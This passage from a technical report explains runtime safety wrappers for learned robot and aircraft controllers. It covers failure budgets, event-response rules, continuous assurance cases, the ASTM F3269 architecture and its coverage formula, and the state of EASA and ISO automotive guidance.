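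Commercial aviation sets a far stricter limit, which Hobbs and colleagues give as a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about one event in a billion flight hours. Meeting it with the same learned controller would require that the filter and the shared faults together let through at most one unsafe request in a million.

### What analysis and operation give each other

In the runtime layer that Zheng and colleagues propose, earlier testing supplies known failure modes and calibrated thresholds, verification supplies monitors and safety constraints, and the system's design supplies the interfaces. For the robot, the layer includes the stopping-distance formula, the allowances for delay and sensor error, and the brake test.

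Engineers get three kinds of information from operation. An intervention identifies a state in which the learned controller issued an unsafe command, and engineers can then use a verifier to search nearby states and see how far the fault extends. A monitor's alarm indicates that an assumption has failed. A near miss may reveal an assumption that nobody wrote down. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping the written assumptions under version control, so that they change together with the model, its training data and its operating conditions.

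Engineers should decide in advance which events require new analysis. The table gives one possible set of rules for the robot.

| Event | Claim in doubt | Immediate response | New analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter corrects one unsafe request | None | Carry on | Add the state to the test set |
| Five unsafe requests occur within 1,000 hours | Learned controller | Reduce speed | Repeat the tests with the filter off and look for a changed condition |
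| A brake test gives less than 1 m/s² | Brakes | Use the lower figure | Find the cause and recompute the safe set |
| Two distance sensors differ by more than 0.2 m | Distance sensor | Stop | Find the faulty sensor and recalibrate it |
| The robot leaves the safe set although no monitor has raised an alarm | Filter, or a missing assumption | Stop every robot of this type | Check the proof, the program and the list of assumptions |
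| Engineers retrain the controller | Learned controller | Keep the old version in use | Repeat the tests and recompute any certified region |

A single correction needs no new analysis, because the budget already includes one per 1,000 hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 100 robots would produce one every ten hours on average. The threshold of five corrections in 1,000 hours balances false alarms against missed changes. If the true rate is still one per 1,000 hours, five or more occur by chance in about 0.4% of 1,000-hour periods. If the rate has risen tenfold, five or more occur in 97% of them.

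The fifth event, in which the robot leaves the safe set with no alarm, is the most serious. When a monitor reports weak brakes, engineers know which claim to repair, but here they do not know what is wrong, and every robot with the same design may have the same fault.

### Arguments that change during operation

Most safety arguments are documents that people update by hand. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that this work is costly and prone to error, and that people tend to overestimate how much of the argument a change affects. The paper's framework links each claim to the evidence and monitors that support it, so that software can mark the affected claims when something changes.

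The framework presents the safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram format that breaks a top claim into smaller claims and evidence. Engineers label the claims that analysis before deployment cannot settle. The framework then works in three phases.

1. **Before deployment**, model checkers verify the design, and the results become evidence in the diagram.
2. **During operation**, one kind of monitor checks the assumptions about sensors and control. If an assumption fails, the software reopens the claim that depends on it and attaches the log. A second kind of monitor tracks a confidence score for each claim and reopens the claim if the score falls below a threshold, such as 0.95.
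3. **After a change or a persistent alarm**, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They decide which to repair first from the importance of each claim and an estimate of the cost of new evidence, then choose a proof, a simulation or a manual review.

If a test showed that the wall robot's brakes were weak, engineers would have to review the claim about the brakes and every claim that depends on it, but the distance sensor's calibration would still be valid. Revising the argument could take days and does not slow the robot down, so the wrapper has to respond within the same control cycle.

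Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate the framework with an inspection robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. Its wrapper has three modes. In *patrol*, the robot follows its route. If the radiation exceeds a first threshold, the wrapper switches to *caution* and the robot continues more slowly. If it exceeds a second, the wrapper switches to *emergency retrieval*, and the robot halts and waits for someone to recover it. A low battery ends the mission in any mode. In *caution* and *emergency retrieval*, the wrapper ignores commands from the operator so that nobody can override it unsafely.

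The scenario also shows why a safety argument has to justify its fallback. Stopping keeps a robot from hitting a wall, but a robot that stops where radiation is high keeps absorbing it, and a person may have to go in to fetch the robot. Slowing down also increases the robot's exposure, because it spends longer in the area. The argument would therefore need evidence that halting is safer than driving back out, and that ignoring an operator who wants to drive out is justified.

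So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the first phase. Their software automatically rewrites parts of the argument when results from PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, change. Engineers still have to link the other model checker's results by hand. The repair process and the monitors that reopen claims exist only as designs, so the case study does not show whether the argument would stay accurate during real operation.

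Engineers also cannot put the confidence score into the budget as a failure rate, because a score of 0.95 expresses how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues, which Abeywickrama and colleagues also cite, links design time and runtime more directly. Ferrando and colleagues write each assumption about the environment as a formal expression and use it in both the model checker and the runtime monitor, so the monitor checks exactly what the proof assumed.

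### The ASTM architecture

Aviation has a published standard for wrappers, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). It covers unmanned aircraft, and parts of it may also suit crewed ones. The standard defines a *complex function* as any part that engineers have not developed to accepted aviation standards. This includes neural networks and ordinary commercial software whose source code is unavailable.

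| Component | Task | In the wall robot |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Normally controls the machine | The learned controller |
| Input manager | Rejects impossible values and compares readings with a model of the motion | Rejects a jump from 6 m to 40 m |
| Safety monitor | Decides which source should be in control | Compares the distance with the stopping distance |
| Switch | Passes on the output of exactly one source | Sends the requested command or the fallback's |
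| Recovery function | Keeps the machine safe | Full braking |

The designer sets two limits. Crossing the inner limit, here the stopping distance plus a margin, triggers the recovery function, after which the machine may return to normal operation or stay under the recovery function's control indefinitely. The whole wrapper counts as having failed if the machine crosses the outer limit, here d = 0. The architecture suits switches best, because a filter does not choose between two sources. Designers of a filter would have to adapt the architecture, which the standard expects users to do.

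The designer must also compute the wrapper's *coverage*:

coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each R is the set of states in which design-time analysis shows that one recovery function works, and each M is the set in which it shows that one monitor detects misbehaviour. The machine may operate only in states that belong to at least one R and at least one M. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that drafted the standard, explains that designers must either cover any other states with a new monitor or recovery function, or forbid operation there.

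Engineers should apply this formula to each hazard separately. Suppose the robot's wall monitor works everywhere, but its person monitor works only in good light. In a dark corridor, the wall monitor and the brakes are both available, so a single calculation for all hazards could count the corridor as covered even though the robot would not detect a person there.

The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires designers to measure the effect of delays, detect failures in the wrapper's own parts, and use the system only within its coverage. It recommends that they prevent rapid switching and keep false alarms at an acceptable rate.

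### Can a wrapper replace evidence about the controller?

ASTM presents runtime assurance as "an alternative to design-time assurance" for a complex function, though its introduction also allows designers to combine the two. Hobbs and colleagues insist that the controller must still deserve some trust. The two positions partly overlap, because Hobbs and colleagues accept that the controller need not meet traditional safety standards, and ASTM advises against using a wrapper to make up for a badly designed function. But ASTM's advice is only a recommendation, so a designer could meet every requirement in the standard without measuring how often the complex function issues an unsafe command.

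The budget shows how much testing that would take. Suppose nobody has tested the wall robot's controller, so engineers have to allow for one unsafe request per hour. To meet the top claim, the filter and all shared faults together may let through only one unsafe request in a million. Testing the filter alone to that level takes about 3 million clean runs near the limit, or almost a year of continuous testing at ten seconds per run. If engineers have good evidence that the controller makes only one unsafe request per 1,000 hours, they need 3,000 runs, which take about eight hours.

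In principle, a wrapper can replace evidence about the controller, but it must then meet the whole safety target alone. Relying on the wrapper in this way may be reasonable if it is small and has a proof and well-tested assumptions. This is much harder to justify if the wrapper depends on a learned perception component or the target is 10⁻⁹.

ASTM also lists easier updates as a benefit, since developers can improve the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. However, an update can make collisions more frequent even if the wrapper stays the same, as the retrained policy in the previous section did. An update is safe only if the wrapper could meet the target with any controller, or if somebody measures the new version before it is used.

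The budget supports the view of Hobbs and colleagues, but it also shows that general confidence in the controller is not enough. Evidence about the controller is most valuable when it comes from conditions where the wrapper fails. If the filter assumes a dry floor, a thousand hours of good driving on dry floors add little to the safety argument, because the filter would have corrected most mistakes there. A much shorter test on a wet floor shows whether the controller brakes early enough when the filter does not.

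Zheng and colleagues avoid the choice by treating system construction, testing and verification as complementary, and their runtime layer uses the results of all three. The figures in the budget also depend on work done before deployment. For example, the claim that a filter misses only one unsafe request in 10,000 rests on a proof, brake tests and sensor measurements. ASTM's definition of coverage likewise depends on design-time analysis. A wrapper can therefore spare engineers from certifying a neural network, but somebody still has to analyse the machine, the fallback and the wrapper.

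The wrapper must be assured as rigorously as the function requires. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, if a failure of the learned component would be serious enough to require aviation's highest assurance level, the wrapper's parts must meet that level too. They also describe earlier work that gives a designer partial credit for any assurance of the complex function. In the failure budget, this credit would correspond to a lower, documented rate of unsafe requests.

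### European guidance and road vehicles

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI in aviation, partly because the EU's AI Act requires them. EASA sorts applications by the role of the human user. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it can decide and act under human oversight. At Level 3, which EASA calls advanced automation, people have little or no ability to intervene in real time.

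In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, which set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, so it does not cover a learned controller that flies without human oversight. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. By September, EASA had neither responded to them nor published the second proposal, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

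EASA's draft guidance covers more than its proposed rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications. The consultation closed on 12 August, but EASA still listed the paper as a proposal on 5 December. Concept papers are not binding, so Europe has only draft guidance, and no rules yet, for the kind of system that most needs a wrapper.

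One idea in the draft resembles a wrapper. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an independent essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes "delegated oversight", in which a separate system takes over from a watchful person. A wrapper could do part of that job, but a human supervisor also notices hazards that no formula covers, so a filter that enforces only a stopping distance would be a poor replacement.

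EASA also expects monitoring to continue after approval. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA suggests that the authorities ask applicants how they will detect falling performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour. The wall robot's table of events would provide part of the answer. In the paper, EASA asks for evidence in proportion to the risk but does not say how much credit a wrapper should get.

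Road-vehicle standards deal with this credit more explicitly. ISO 26262, which covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Its 2018 edition lets engineers split a grade D requirement between a function and a safety mechanism that monitors it. The mechanism can take the full grade D while the function follows ordinary quality management, if the two are sufficiently independent. In the robot's budget, this independence corresponds to the claim about shared faults, which is the hardest to support with data.

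A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera system that fails to recognise a person in low sun. Giving the wrapper a higher grade does not solve this problem if the wrapper relies on the same camera. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the approach of both standards to AI components in vehicles.
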